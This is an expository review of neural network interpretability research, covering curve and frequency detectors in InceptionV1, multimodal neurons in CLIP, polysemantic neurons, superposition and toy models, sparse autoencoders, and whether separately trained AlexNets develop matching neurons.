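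Photographs that excite these neurons often show a sharp object against a blurred background, such as a hummingbird's head feathers or the mesh of a microphone, but the neurons also fire where the texture changes and no object ends. Schubert and colleagues therefore rejected the simpler label "boundary detector". They then made pictures with one texture on each side of a line, varying the angle of the line and the ratio between the two textures' frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the 15 neurons covered the full 360 degrees.

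The weights show how the network builds these detectors. The strongest connections come from two groups of neurons in the previous layer, and the groups are the same for all the detectors. Schubert and colleagues separated them with a factorisation, which approximates a detector's weights as

weight(position, neuron) ≈ H(position) · h(neuron) + L(position) · l(neuron).

Here h lists how strongly each earlier neuron belongs to the first group, and l does the same for the second. H and L give each group's effect at each position. H is positive on one side of the detector's window and negative on the other, and L is nearly the mirror image of H.

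Schubert and colleagues tested what the groups respond to by treating h and l as directions and using pictures with a single frequency. The h direction responded to high frequencies and the l direction to low ones, mostly regardless of angle. Each detector therefore combines the same two groups in a different spatial arrangement. In InceptionV1, the connections between these layers pass through a small number of channels, which may make the groups look cleaner than they would otherwise, but they found a similar division in networks without this bottleneck.

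The next layer uses high-low frequency detectors as one clue to where objects end. Of the 20 neurons in that layer with the largest weights from these detectors, eight help detect boundaries. Many of them respond regardless of which side has the finer texture, which makes sense because either the object or its background may be in focus.

The explanation in this case predicted the responses to artificial textures and also fitted the weights. This is stronger evidence than matching a set of pictures, because people can invent an explanation for almost any set after seeing it. Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors also appeared in other image classifiers.

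### Neurons for people, places and moods

Curves and textures are visible in the pixels, but the neurons in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, by Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), respond to things with no common appearance. These neurons are in CLIP, an OpenAI model with one network for images and another for text. OpenAI trained the two networks on images and text from the internet to give matching outputs for an image and its caption. The neurons studied are in the image network, so they can respond to writing only when it appears in a picture.

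Neuron 244 in one version of CLIP responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and drawings of him, and to a picture of the word "spider". No shared shape or texture could explain this range of responses. Goh and colleagues compared the neuron with a face detector in InceptionV1, which responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text. They also cite a parallel in the human hippocampus, the Halle Berry neuron, which has a similar range of responses.

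However, neuron 244 also fires for real spiders, and for other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films and comics. A neuron like this can be said to detect one thing only if a cluster of associations counts as one thing. Goh and colleagues accept this, and compare these neurons to topics rather than to grandmother cells. They also point out that CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of neurons rather than a dedicated neuron for each.

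For three neurons, they examined the full range of activations. They collected pictures from evenly spaced bands, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and a labeller sorted them without seeing the activations. (The values can be negative because they were recorded before the activation function.)

The first neuron responds to Donald Trump. Among about 650 pictures, more than 90% of those that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to him, including caricatures and campaign hats. Associates such as Mike Pence activated it more weakly. The labeller also noticed that pictures about black and gay rights had strongly negative activations, but there were only four such pictures. The team therefore took the top ten results from an image search for each subject, without looking at their activations first. Their activations were mostly between about −3 and −6 standard deviations.

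The second neuron responds most strongly to words and images related to mental illness, such as "depression" and "therapy", and more weakly to sad faces and pictures of drugs. Its activation is negative for sports and music events.

The neuron that Goh and colleagues call the East Africa neuron shows why weaker activations matter. In a sample of more than 400 pictures, the strongest activations came mainly from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are much more common, came mostly from pictures of people of African descent. Anyone who inspected only the top pictures would conclude that the neuron responds to a place and miss that it more often responds to ethnicity. The "East Africa" label is also doubtful, because the country name that activates the neuron most strongly is Ghana, which is in West Africa.

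These samples measure precision but not recall. A picture of Trump that failed to activate the Trump neuron would have an activation near zero, making it hard to find among the vast number of unrelated pictures. To test recall, the team searched the web for photographs of 11 public figures speaking at a microphone and compared the neuron's response to each person. This is a reasonable check, but they discarded pictures that did not show the face clearly, which probably removed many of the pictures the neuron was likely to miss.

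### Testing the account with written labels

If CLIP uses the same neurons for an object and for words about it, writing on a picture should change what the network recognises. Goh and colleagues found a neuron that responds to piggy banks and also to "price", "cheap" and dollar signs. They predicted that adding dollar signs would make the classifier mistake other objects for piggy banks. To test such predictions, they printed a short text eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing about 7% to 8% of the pixels. Without any text, the classifier labelled 74.2% of the photographs correctly.

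| Text printed on the picture | Class the text was meant to produce | Pictures classified that way |
|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

The researchers found "shark" by searching the names of ImageNet classes, and the other three by inspecting neurons. Those three are the better test, because "trash", "meow" and dollar signs don't appear in the names of the resulting classes. The network must have connected the text with the object by meaning rather than spelling. The classifier was linear, with fixed weights for each class on CLIP's activations, so the text must have changed the same activations that the classifier uses to recognise the objects.

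The errors show less about single neurons. Goh and colleagues do not report removing the piggy bank neuron and repeating the test, so other neurons may have carried the effect. A successful prediction also doesn't show that a neuron has only one meaning, since the neuron behind the "trash" result responds to necklaces too. And the classifier had to choose one class for a picture that contained both an object and a word, so some of its errors reflect that forced choice more than confusion between the two.

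A smaller experiment did change single neurons. Goh and colleagues first worked out which image neurons contribute to CLIP's match with sentences such as "I feel bored". They found that "bored" combines a neuron for relaxation with one for grumpiness. Then, for each emotion they illustrated, they gave the image network a blank picture, raised the activation of the most important neuron, and confirmed that the match with the emotion word improved. This shows that the neuron affects the output in the direction its label suggests.

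Neurons of this kind may not require training on images and text together, as CLIP had. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes neurons in language models trained only on text. When an added component feeds images into the models, these neurons respond to particular visual features and make related words more likely to come next.

### Rare causes, later layers and months of work

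Olah and colleagues acknowledge that their seven arguments do not fully exclude a second cause of firing, and claim only that any such cause must be rare or produce weaker activations. Sampling can also miss a rare cause. If a second cause accounts for 6% of the pictures in one band of activation, a labeller who examines 50 random pictures from that band will still see only curves about one time in 20, since 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. Reading the weights helps to the extent that someone understands them.

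The strongest evidence also comes from early layers. In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. The team must therefore have understood less than 30% of the neurons in the later layers. Those neurons are harder to test because they respond to more complex objects. Drawing a dog's head from every angle requires a 3D model, while a curve takes only a few lines of code.

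Olah reported one experiment on a more complex feature, in which removing a detector for right-facing animal heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right. The slides give no figures, so it is hard to tell how large or specific the effect was. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) attributes the limited success of this kind of analysis in later layers to the number of polysemantic neurons there. In one case, the network forms a clean car detector and then spreads its signal over neurons that mainly detect dogs.

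The work was also slow. The team expected to understand the curve detectors in a week and spent months on them. For CLIP, one researcher labelled more than 1,500 pictures to study three neurons. Nobody could examine a whole network this way, and the researchers chose cases that looked promising, so these studies cannot show how many neurons would pass the same tests.

Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 neurons from one of CLIP's layers and judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% uninterpretable. With a sample this small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. They based these judgements on synthetic images and on the photographs and words that activated each neuron most. This kind of check can miss things, as the East Africa neuron shows.

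### Later studies of the curve detectors

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to the same neurons with sparse autoencoders. These approximate a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a learned direction, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature in the picture. Training penalises the total strength of the features, so only a few are active at a time. Because there can be more features than neurons, the method can find features that have no neuron of their own.

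Some of the features closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded to curves at angles those neurons did not cover. The ten neurons were therefore real curve detectors, but not the network's complete set. To avoid being misled by the strongest activations, Gorton inspected pictures from ten evenly spaced bands between zero and each feature's maximum.

Gorton also found that one double curve neuron split mainly into three features: one for each of its two curves, and one that responded to both. With a stronger penalty, the double feature became weaker and the two single ones stronger. This fits Gorton's earlier suspicion that the double feature was a failure of the autoencoder, but it also shows that the number of features depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

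Even a neuron with a sensible label may combine two features. Schubert and colleagues had shown that high-low frequency detectors feed into boundary detectors. One of those boundary detectors preferred boundaries with fur on one side, and the autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Gorton presents these cases as examples and does not measure how common they are.

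In 2026, researchers questioned whether single directions are the right units for curves. Fel, Kowal and Byun's *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* describes a method that looks for small groups of directions, called blocks, that are active together. The accompanying paper, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), reports that a single block stayed active for curves at every angle and captured the whole family, which neurons and autoencoder features both split into pieces.

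Within this block, Fel and colleagues found components that respond to a turning curve at different rates. One peaks once in a full turn, another peaks twice, and others peak more often. A neuron's response to a curve at angle θ can then be written as a sum of such waves:

a(θ) = c₀ + c₁ cos(θ − φ₁) + c₂ cos(2θ − φ₂) + …,

where the c values set the size of each wave and the φ values set where it peaks. Some curve neurons in InceptionV1 respond again when a curve turns by 180 degrees, and Fel and colleagues explain this by the second wave, which repeats at that interval.

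The waves alone are weak evidence that the network treats all curves as one unit. Any smooth response that repeats every 360 degrees is a sum of such waves, and a set of similar neurons spaced evenly around the circle would produce these waves automatically. The block describes the family more compactly, but it is compatible with the original finding that each neuron responds to curves at its own preferred angle. To choose between the two descriptions, researchers would need to test whether later layers use the block as a whole or depend on particular neurons within it.

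## When was it noticed that one neuron can respond to unrelated things, and how was this explained?

### Wheels and faces, turtles and divers

Researchers first mentioned neurons with unrelated functions in passing. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of AlexNet to see whether they developed the same neurons. In a list of ideas for future work, they noted that visualisation tools had revealed neurons that respond to both wheels and faces. They asked whether networks learn such neurons consistently because they are useful, or whether they are noisy, imperfect features that training happened to settle on. They gave no pictures or counts of these neurons, but suggested retraining the network to see whether they reappear, as useful mixtures should and accidental ones should not.

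A year later, Nguyen and colleagues looked closely at one candidate. They took the 1,000 photographs that activated it most, out of 50,000 that the network had not seen in training, and clustered them as they had for the grocery store neuron. They represented each photograph by the activations of a whole layer, then reduced these to two dimensions so that similar photographs lay close together. They used each cluster as the starting point for a synthetic image.

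The neuron was in fc6, AlexNet's first fully connected layer. Its synthetic image looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated it most included turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks, so Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the neuron detects "something underwater".

The clusters did not support this label, because they contained bells, human faces and trucks as well as divers and sharks. The optimisation also produced much the same image, a turtle with goggles, whichever cluster it started from. For another neuron in the layer, it produced a cross between a yellow dog and a bathtub.

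Nguyen and colleagues then tried two methods that highlight the pixels responsible for a neuron's activation. One gave results too noisy to interpret. The other picked out the outlines of divers and sharks, but also those of a bell, human heads and car wheels. The researchers could not tell whether the neuron mixed several concepts, responded to something less obvious that all the pictures shared, such as a round outline resembling goggles, or was one part of a distributed code and meant little by itself.

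Using 1,000 photographs may have caused part of the difficulty. The collection has only 50 for each class, so even a perfect ostrich detector would have 950 pictures of other things among its top 1,000. The bells and trucks may therefore have excited the fc6 neuron only weakly. Nguyen and colleagues also tried selections as small as 25 photographs, but saw no improvement in the synthetic images.

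### The cat-and-car neuron and the word "polysemantic"

*Feature Visualization* described a clearer case in November 2017: channel 55 of the InceptionV1 layer mixed4e, often written 4e:55. To find everything that excites a neuron, its authors optimised several images together and rewarded them for being different:

maximise Σᵢ a(xᵢ) − λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ cos(Gᵢ, Gⱼ),

where a(xᵢ) is the neuron's activation on image xᵢ, Gᵢ records which channels in a layer are active together in that image, cos is cosine similarity, and λ sets how much the differences count. For another neuron, this produced several kinds of ball. For 4e:55 it produced cats, foxes and cars.

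A whole car body is unlikely to be a stray detail, although the article warned that rewarding differences can add unrelated details, such as eyes. These images also separated into distinct objects, which the turtle with goggles never did.

*Feature Visualization* called such neurons "strange mixtures of ideas" but did not use the word "polysemantic". The word seems to have first appeared in March 2018, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which mentions "poly-semantic" neurons that respond to a mixture such as "cat" and "car". The paper proposed displays that represent each neuron by one picture, which is misleading if the neuron has two meanings. *Zoom In* made the term standard in 2020.

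Later researchers found many more examples. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and perhaps to boats.

### Concepts spread over several channels

Examples don't show how common mixing is. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how far single channels and single concepts correspond, using AlexNet and the labelled pictures from Network Dissection. For each of 682 concepts with pixel labels, they found the channel that best outlined the concept. They also trained a weighted combination of all the channels in the layer, which marks a position as part of the concept if

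Σₖ wₖ · [aₖ > Tₖ] > 0,

where the bracket is 1 if channel k exceeds its threshold Tₖ at that position and 0 otherwise. They compared the two on pictures kept out of training.

In the fifth convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well as the best single channel for 75.7% of concepts, and for 88.1% when the task was to say whether a picture contained the concept. For most kinds of concept, accuracy on this second task stopped improving once the combination used about 50 of the layer's 256 channels.

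A combination should usually score higher than a single channel, because a single channel is a combination with one nonzero weight. Most of the concepts for which it scored lower had few training examples or covered very small areas, so the learned weights were unreliable. The size of the gain is more informative. Combinations scored two to four times as high as single channels in networks trained on labels, and five to six times as high in networks trained without labels, which suggests that networks trained without labels spread concepts more widely across channels.

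Fong and Vedaldi also asked whether one channel serves many concepts. In the first layer, about 15% of channels were the best match for at least 20 concepts each. This is weak evidence that those channels mix unrelated concepts, because every concept must have a best channel, however poor the match, and the 682 concepts average more than ten per channel in that layer. In the fifth layer, concepts that shared a channel often had something in common. Channel 66, for example, responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so it was multifaceted rather than polysemantic.

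### Describing a neuron with a formula

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, were the first to count polysemantic neurons in an image classifier separately from neurons with one broad meaning. They described each neuron with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", instead of the single label that Network Dissection gives.

The search starts with the single concepts that best match the neuron's strongest 0.5% of activations. It keeps the ten best formulas, extends each with another concept using AND, OR or NOT, and repeats until the formulas contain ten concepts. It scores formulas by IoU, the same overlap measure that Network Dissection uses.

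They applied this to the last 512 channels of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. The average could not fall, because the search can keep a shorter formula when longer ones don't score higher, but the longer formulas also corrected some labels. Network Dissection had labelled channel 106 a bullring detector, with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula includes baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and other sports grounds, but excludes football fields, and has an IoU of 0.17.

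Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 randomly chosen channels and their formulas:

| What the channel responds to | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One idea, named by related concepts | 50 | Towers |
| One idea, named by concepts that seem unrelated | 28 | "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" |
| A narrower version of one concept | 10 | Water that is not blue |
| At least some unrelated concepts | 40 | – |

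About 31% of the sampled channels were polysemantic. With a sample of this size, the true share in the layer could be between about 23% and 39%.

The second row shows why a person still has to look at the pictures. A cradle, a bus and a fire escape all have vertical rails, but the labelled dataset has no concept for vertical rails, so anyone who read only the formula would have called this channel polysemantic. If the researchers overlooked similar links in other channels, the 31% figure is too high.

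Other features of the method could make it too low. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out that the formulas describe only the highest activations. They divide each neuron's activations into ranges and find a formula for each one, which can reveal a second meaning at lower levels. The search can also miss the best formula, because Mu and Andreas had to take a shortcut. Checking every formula in their setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, according to *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025).

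Mu and Andreas also studied a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and their formulas showed that it used crude shortcuts. One neuron fired mainly when the two sentences shared most of their words, although its formula also included first sentences containing "basket" or "tv". The better a formula matched a neuron, the less accurate the network was when that neuron fired (a correlation of −0.60), whereas in the image network the correlation was positive (0.31). So a neuron with a clear meaning does not necessarily mean that the network is working well.

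### Patterns in transformer neurons

In a transformer, each MLP neuron has a list of incoming weights that determines which texts activate it. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) calls this list a key. For each key in a sample, people read the pieces of training text that activated it most and described any patterns they saw. For almost every key, a small set of patterns covered most of the texts. One key responded to text ending in the word "substitutes".

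The average was 3.6 patterns per neuron, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong. This figure is not a count of unrelated meanings, because the study did not test whether a neuron's patterns were related. Several patterns can describe the same texts, for example when a group of passages shares both a final word and a topic.

The same post cites a later and much larger test, in which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in a GPT-2 model. The explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or about 1.7%. Polysemantic neurons would produce this result, but so would neurons with no recognisable meaning and neurons whose meaning GPT-4 missed.

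The number of neurons counted as polysemantic depends on what a researcher accepts as one concept. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses "faceted" for a neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons, and "polysemantic" for one that responds to dice and poetry. It acknowledges that the distinction is subjective for now.

Automated scores have the same problem. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) reports that channels in a later layer of an image classifier score as much more polysemantic than those in an earlier layer. But it gives high-scoring channels in the later layer labels such as "dog faces" and "car wheels", which sound like single concepts. The index may partly measure how varied the images that activate a channel look.

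### Explanations before 2022

The simplest explanation is that a neuron has one meaning that people fail to recognise. The vertical rails channel is a real example. A comment on the LessWrong post gives a hypothetical one, a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system, which rises both when the system warms up and when two separate gases mix. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics would call it polysemantic. Nobody can completely rule this explanation out, but it is hard to apply to the cat-and-car neuron.

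Li and colleagues suggested that imperfect training causes the mixtures, which would make them accidents. If so, the mixtures should differ from one training run to the next, and better training should remove some of them.

A third explanation is that neurons are mixed because the network uses a distributed code. In the codes that Hinton and colleagues described in 1986, every unit helps to represent many things, so each unit would seem to have many meanings. Fong and Vedaldi added that a layer usually has far fewer channels than the number of concepts the network may need to understand a scene, so it must represent at least some concepts with combinations of channels. A distributed code explains why neurons might be shared, but not why many neurons have one clear meaning.

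Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2014) offered a reason for that in their work on memory. They studied the "superposition catastrophe", which occurs when a network has to represent two things at once over the same units. The two patterns add up, and the sum may be impossible to separate. When they trained a recurrent network to hold several words in memory at once, it developed units that each stood for one letter or word, and it developed more of these units when it had to hold more words. A network should therefore share neurons only between things that rarely occur together.

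(The word "superposition" can cause confusion here. For Bowers and colleagues, it means adding up patterns that are active at the same moment. In later interpretability research, it means storing more features than there are dimensions, which works only if such sums are rare.)

Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2018) found a similar kind of sharing in word embeddings. A word such as "tie" has several senses but only one list of numbers. They showed that this list is approximately a weighted sum,

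v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(clothing) + α₂ v(drawn match) + …,

with larger weights for more common senses. They could recover the senses by searching for about 2,000 directions such that each word needs no more than five of them. The embeddings had only 300 dimensions, so there were several times more directions than dimensions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) cites this work among its sources on polysemantic neurons, although it concerned words and not neurons.

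### A car detector spread over dog neurons

In 2020, Olah and colleagues gave an example of a network creating a polysemantic neuron, which none of these explanations had included. In the InceptionV1 layer mixed4c, they found a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The weights to the next layer spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, although Olah and colleagues had expected to find another car detector there.

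The network had already separated cars from dogs before it mixed them again, so a failure to separate them does not explain the mixed neurons. Olah and colleagues called this mixing superposition and suggested that it frees neurons for more important tasks. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear together.

Suppose neuron a fires for one type of dog and neuron b for another, and that a car activates both at 0.7. The next layer detects cars by checking whether 0.7a + 0.7b exceeds 0.8.

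| Contents of the picture | a | b | 0.7a + 0.7b | Does the network detect a car? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type of dog | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | No |
| Second type of dog | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | No |
| Car | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.98 | Yes |
| Both types of dog | 1 | 1 | 1.40 | Yes, wrongly |

Both neurons are polysemantic, since each responds to a type of dog and to cars. The network can still recognise all three things with only two neurons. It can find the first type of dog with a − b, which is 1 for that dog, 0 for a car and −1 for the other dog.

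The code fails when both dogs appear. The sum (1, 1) looks like an unusually strong car, and a − b is 0, so the network fails to detect either dog. This is a small-scale example of the superposition catastrophe. If pictures with both dogs are rare, the occasional error may be worth accepting to gain a third detector.

The problem is less severe in a real layer than in this two-neuron example. Here, the car's direction overlaps heavily with each dog's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.7. In a layer of 512 neurons, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about ±1/√512, or ±0.04. Olah and colleagues note that an n-dimensional space can hold only n exactly perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular.

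Their evidence was a single circuit, which they interpreted by reading the weights. They did not show that the network used the shared neurons to save space, for example by training a wider network and checking whether the mixing decreased.

### What the toy models added

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea in networks small enough to understand completely. Their main model receives a list of features x, compresses it into a shorter list h, and tries to recover the original:

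h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction the model assigns to one feature. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the error Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The researchers chose the number of features, their importance and how often each was absent, so they knew exactly what the model had to represent, which no one knows for a real image classifier.

In one example, the model had five features and only two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, it represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and ignored the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

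A short calculation shows why absence matters. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine similarity of 0.31, and the others have a similarity of −0.81. If the directions have length 1 and only feature 1 is present, the values before the ReLU, without b, are

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31.

Setting every b to −0.31 turns these into 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0. The model recovers feature 1, though too weakly, and removes all the interference. But if features 1 and 3 are both present, they largely cancel each other out, leaving 0.19 for each. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.31 from each, or 0.62 in total. Subtracting 0.31 and applying the ReLU then reduces features 1 and 3 to zero and leaves only feature 2, which wasn't present.

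If each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are present in about 8% of cases. If each is present 1% of the time, this happens in about 0.1% of cases. The model therefore loses less by packing features together when they are rarer.

This explains how features can outnumber dimensions, but not why only some neurons are polysemantic, because h has no activation function and so no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained models with an activation function on the hidden layer. According to the summary in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), these models could contain both single-meaning and polysemantic neurons, and the polysemantic ones could perform some kinds of computation. In one task, the model had to calculate the absolute values of more inputs than it had neurons.

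*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, which appeared a month later, measures how much of a dimension each feature receives. For feature i, with direction Wᵢ, its capacity is

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)².

A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and overlap with other features reduces this. The total cannot exceed the number of dimensions, so training can be seen as dividing a limited capacity among features. In the example with two dogs and a car, each dog has a capacity of about 0.67 and the car about 0.5, for a total of 1.83 out of 2. In the pentagon, each of the five features has a capacity of 0.4.

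These models show that superposition can arise from ordinary training, and under what conditions. They use artificial, independent features, so they don't show how much of the mixing in InceptionV1 or GPT-2 is due to superposition.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, and each feature is a direction, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But this can also happen when the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent two features with the perpendicular directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), and both neurons would then respond to both features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* points out this possibility, which is most likely in layers without a privileged basis.

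Features are easier to separate when their directions are perpendicular, because a rotation of the layer can then give each feature its own axis. No rotation can do this when there are more features than dimensions. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the large literature on "disentangling" representations almost always assumes a small number of underlying variables, so its methods may solve only the easier problem.

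The post gives other ways in which a neuron could seem polysemantic. Suppose a network has to multiply two numbers. It can use the identity

xy = (x + y)² / 4 − (x − y)² / 4,

with some neurons that respond to x + y and others that respond to x − y. Someone who varied x and y separately would find neurons that respond to both and might call them polysemantic. But there are only two quantities and two directions, so nothing is in superposition. One could also argue that x + y is the natural feature and that the researcher was looking for the wrong one.

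A network might also represent some features in ways that no single direction captures. In a fully linear network, multiplying all the activations in one layer by the same number would not change which class scores highest. The LessWrong post *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* therefore argues that such scaling can test whether only direction matters. It reports that in InceptionV1, scaling one layer's activations did change the meaning of the activations in later layers.

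The post's author still thinks superposition probably causes a substantial share of polysemanticity, and acknowledges not having demonstrated the alternatives in a real model. These alternatives seem least convincing for neurons that respond to both dice and poetry, since it is hard to think of a calculation that would need to combine the two.

### Separating the mixture with sparse autoencoders

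If superposition is the cause and only a few features are active at once, researchers should be able to recover the features as directions. They search for these directions with sparse autoencoders, whose training penalises the total strength of the directions used.

The example with dogs and cars shows why this can work. An autoencoder could describe the car's activations, (0.7, 0.7), as 0.7 of each dog direction, for a total strength of 1.4. With a separate car direction, it needs a strength of only 0.99, so the penalty favours a third feature even though there are only two neurons.

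It also shows how the method can go wrong. When both dogs are present, the activations are (1, 1). Describing these correctly takes a total strength of 2, while describing them as a strong car takes only 1.41, so the penalty favours the wrong answer. A sparse description is therefore not always the true one, and the activations of a single layer may not contain enough information to determine which description is correct.

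The method had its first major success in language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They obtained more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Human raters found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Gorton later used the same method to separate a few mixed neurons in InceptionV1.

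*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* supports the same conclusion using classifiers trained on labelled concepts. According to the LessWrong post, it found many polysemantic neurons in the Pythia language models, and found that combinations of a few such neurons could identify a concept cleanly. These classifiers can find only concepts that someone thought to label, but they don't rely on the autoencoder's penalty.

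Sparse autoencoders have not produced a definitive list of features, because the features they find depend on how many directions the researcher chooses and how strong the sparsity penalty is. Fel and colleagues' 2026 work on curves also suggests that single directions may not always be the right units.

Autoencoder results also raise doubts about details of the toy models. In Elhage and colleagues' model, any small positive interference counts as an error. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that autoencoders work better than the standard kind when they in effect round small positive values down to zero. According to the LessWrong post, this is a sign that real networks learn to ignore small amounts of interference, in which case they could pack in more features than the toy models suggest. The DeepMind researchers did not interpret their result this way.

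A polysemantic neuron can still help explain what a model does. For example, a neuron that responds to both dice and poetry can have a clear role in a text about poetry, where dice rarely come up. This fits the success of MLP neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

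## Do separately trained vision networks develop the same neurons?

Researchers broadly agree that separately trained vision networks develop the same neurons in their first layer. When trained on natural photographs, convolutional networks reliably develop first-layer Gabor filters, which are striped patches that respond to edges at a particular angle, along with filters that respond to colour. Olah and colleagues call it a widely accepted fact that Gabor filters recur. But first-layer neurons take pixels directly as input and have few weights, which limits how much they can differ. Neurons in later layers can vary far more, and two networks could reach the same accuracy with quite different ones.

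Olah and colleagues also write that if the same features form in every vision network, researchers could catalogue them once, in a kind of "periodic table of visual features". Otherwise, they say, researchers would have to concentrate on a few especially important networks.

### Pairing the neurons of two AlexNets

In 2015, Li and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet using the same slightly modified AlexNet architecture. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, and each classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the validation images correctly.

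The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If you swap two neurons and move their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the network gives exactly the same answers. Neuron 12 in one network therefore has no reason to correspond to neuron 12 in another, and Li and colleagues had to search for each neuron's counterpart. They ran the validation pictures through two of the networks and calculated the correlation between every pair of neurons in the same layer:

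r(i, j) = E[ (xᵢ − μᵢ)(yⱼ − μⱼ) ] / (σᵢ σⱼ),

where xᵢ is the activation of neuron i in the first network, yⱼ is the activation of neuron j in the second, and μ and σ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation. E averages over pictures and, in convolutional layers, over positions. The correlation ignores scale, so a neuron that always fires twice as strongly as its counterpart still has a correlation of 1 with it.

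They then paired the neurons in two ways. Best-match pairing gives each neuron in the first network its most correlated neuron in the second, even if another neuron already has the same partner. One-to-one pairing uses every neuron once and maximises the total correlation. Suppose the first network has neurons A and B, the second has P and Q, and the correlations are:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
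| B | 0.8 | 0.3 |

P is the best match for both A and B. One-to-one pairing puts A with P and B with Q, because those correlations total 1.2, while A with Q and B with P would total 1.0. This leaves B with a correlation of only 0.3.

Li and colleagues suggested that this happens when two networks have different numbers of neurons for the same thing. If one network has six neurons for faces and the other has five, the sixth gets an almost unrelated partner. For most neurons, however, the two methods agreed.

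Some neurons had nearly perfect counterparts, but others had none. In the first layer, the best-match correlations ranged from almost 1 down to about 0.3. Later layers matched much less well:

| Layer | Channels | Share with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

A correlation of 0.5 is a low threshold, because one neuron then accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other (0.5² = 0.25). Only about 30 of the 384 channels in conv4 reached it.

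The method could also miss real counterparts. It compares activations position by position, so two dog detectors would correlate poorly if one fired at the snout and the other at the ears. It also compares neurons only within the same layer. The choice of correlation as the measure seems to matter less. Li and colleagues repeated the pairing with mutual information, which can detect nonlinear relationships, and seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same.

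### Predicting one neuron from several

A neuron that matches no single neuron in another network may still correspond to a small group of them. To find such groups, Li and colleagues predicted each neuron's activation in the second network from a weighted sum of activations in the first, with an L1 penalty to keep the number of neurons used small.

In conv1, the prediction used an average of 4.7 of the 96 neurons and had an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. In conv2, it used an average of 2.5 of the 256 neurons and had an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372 without the penalty.

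The sparse predictions for conv2 used few neurons, but they were not very accurate. Under the heaviest penalty, the error in both layers was just over 0.51, which is presumably the error of a model that predicts almost nothing. Relative to that baseline, the sparse predictions removed about half of the error in conv1 but only about a quarter in conv2.

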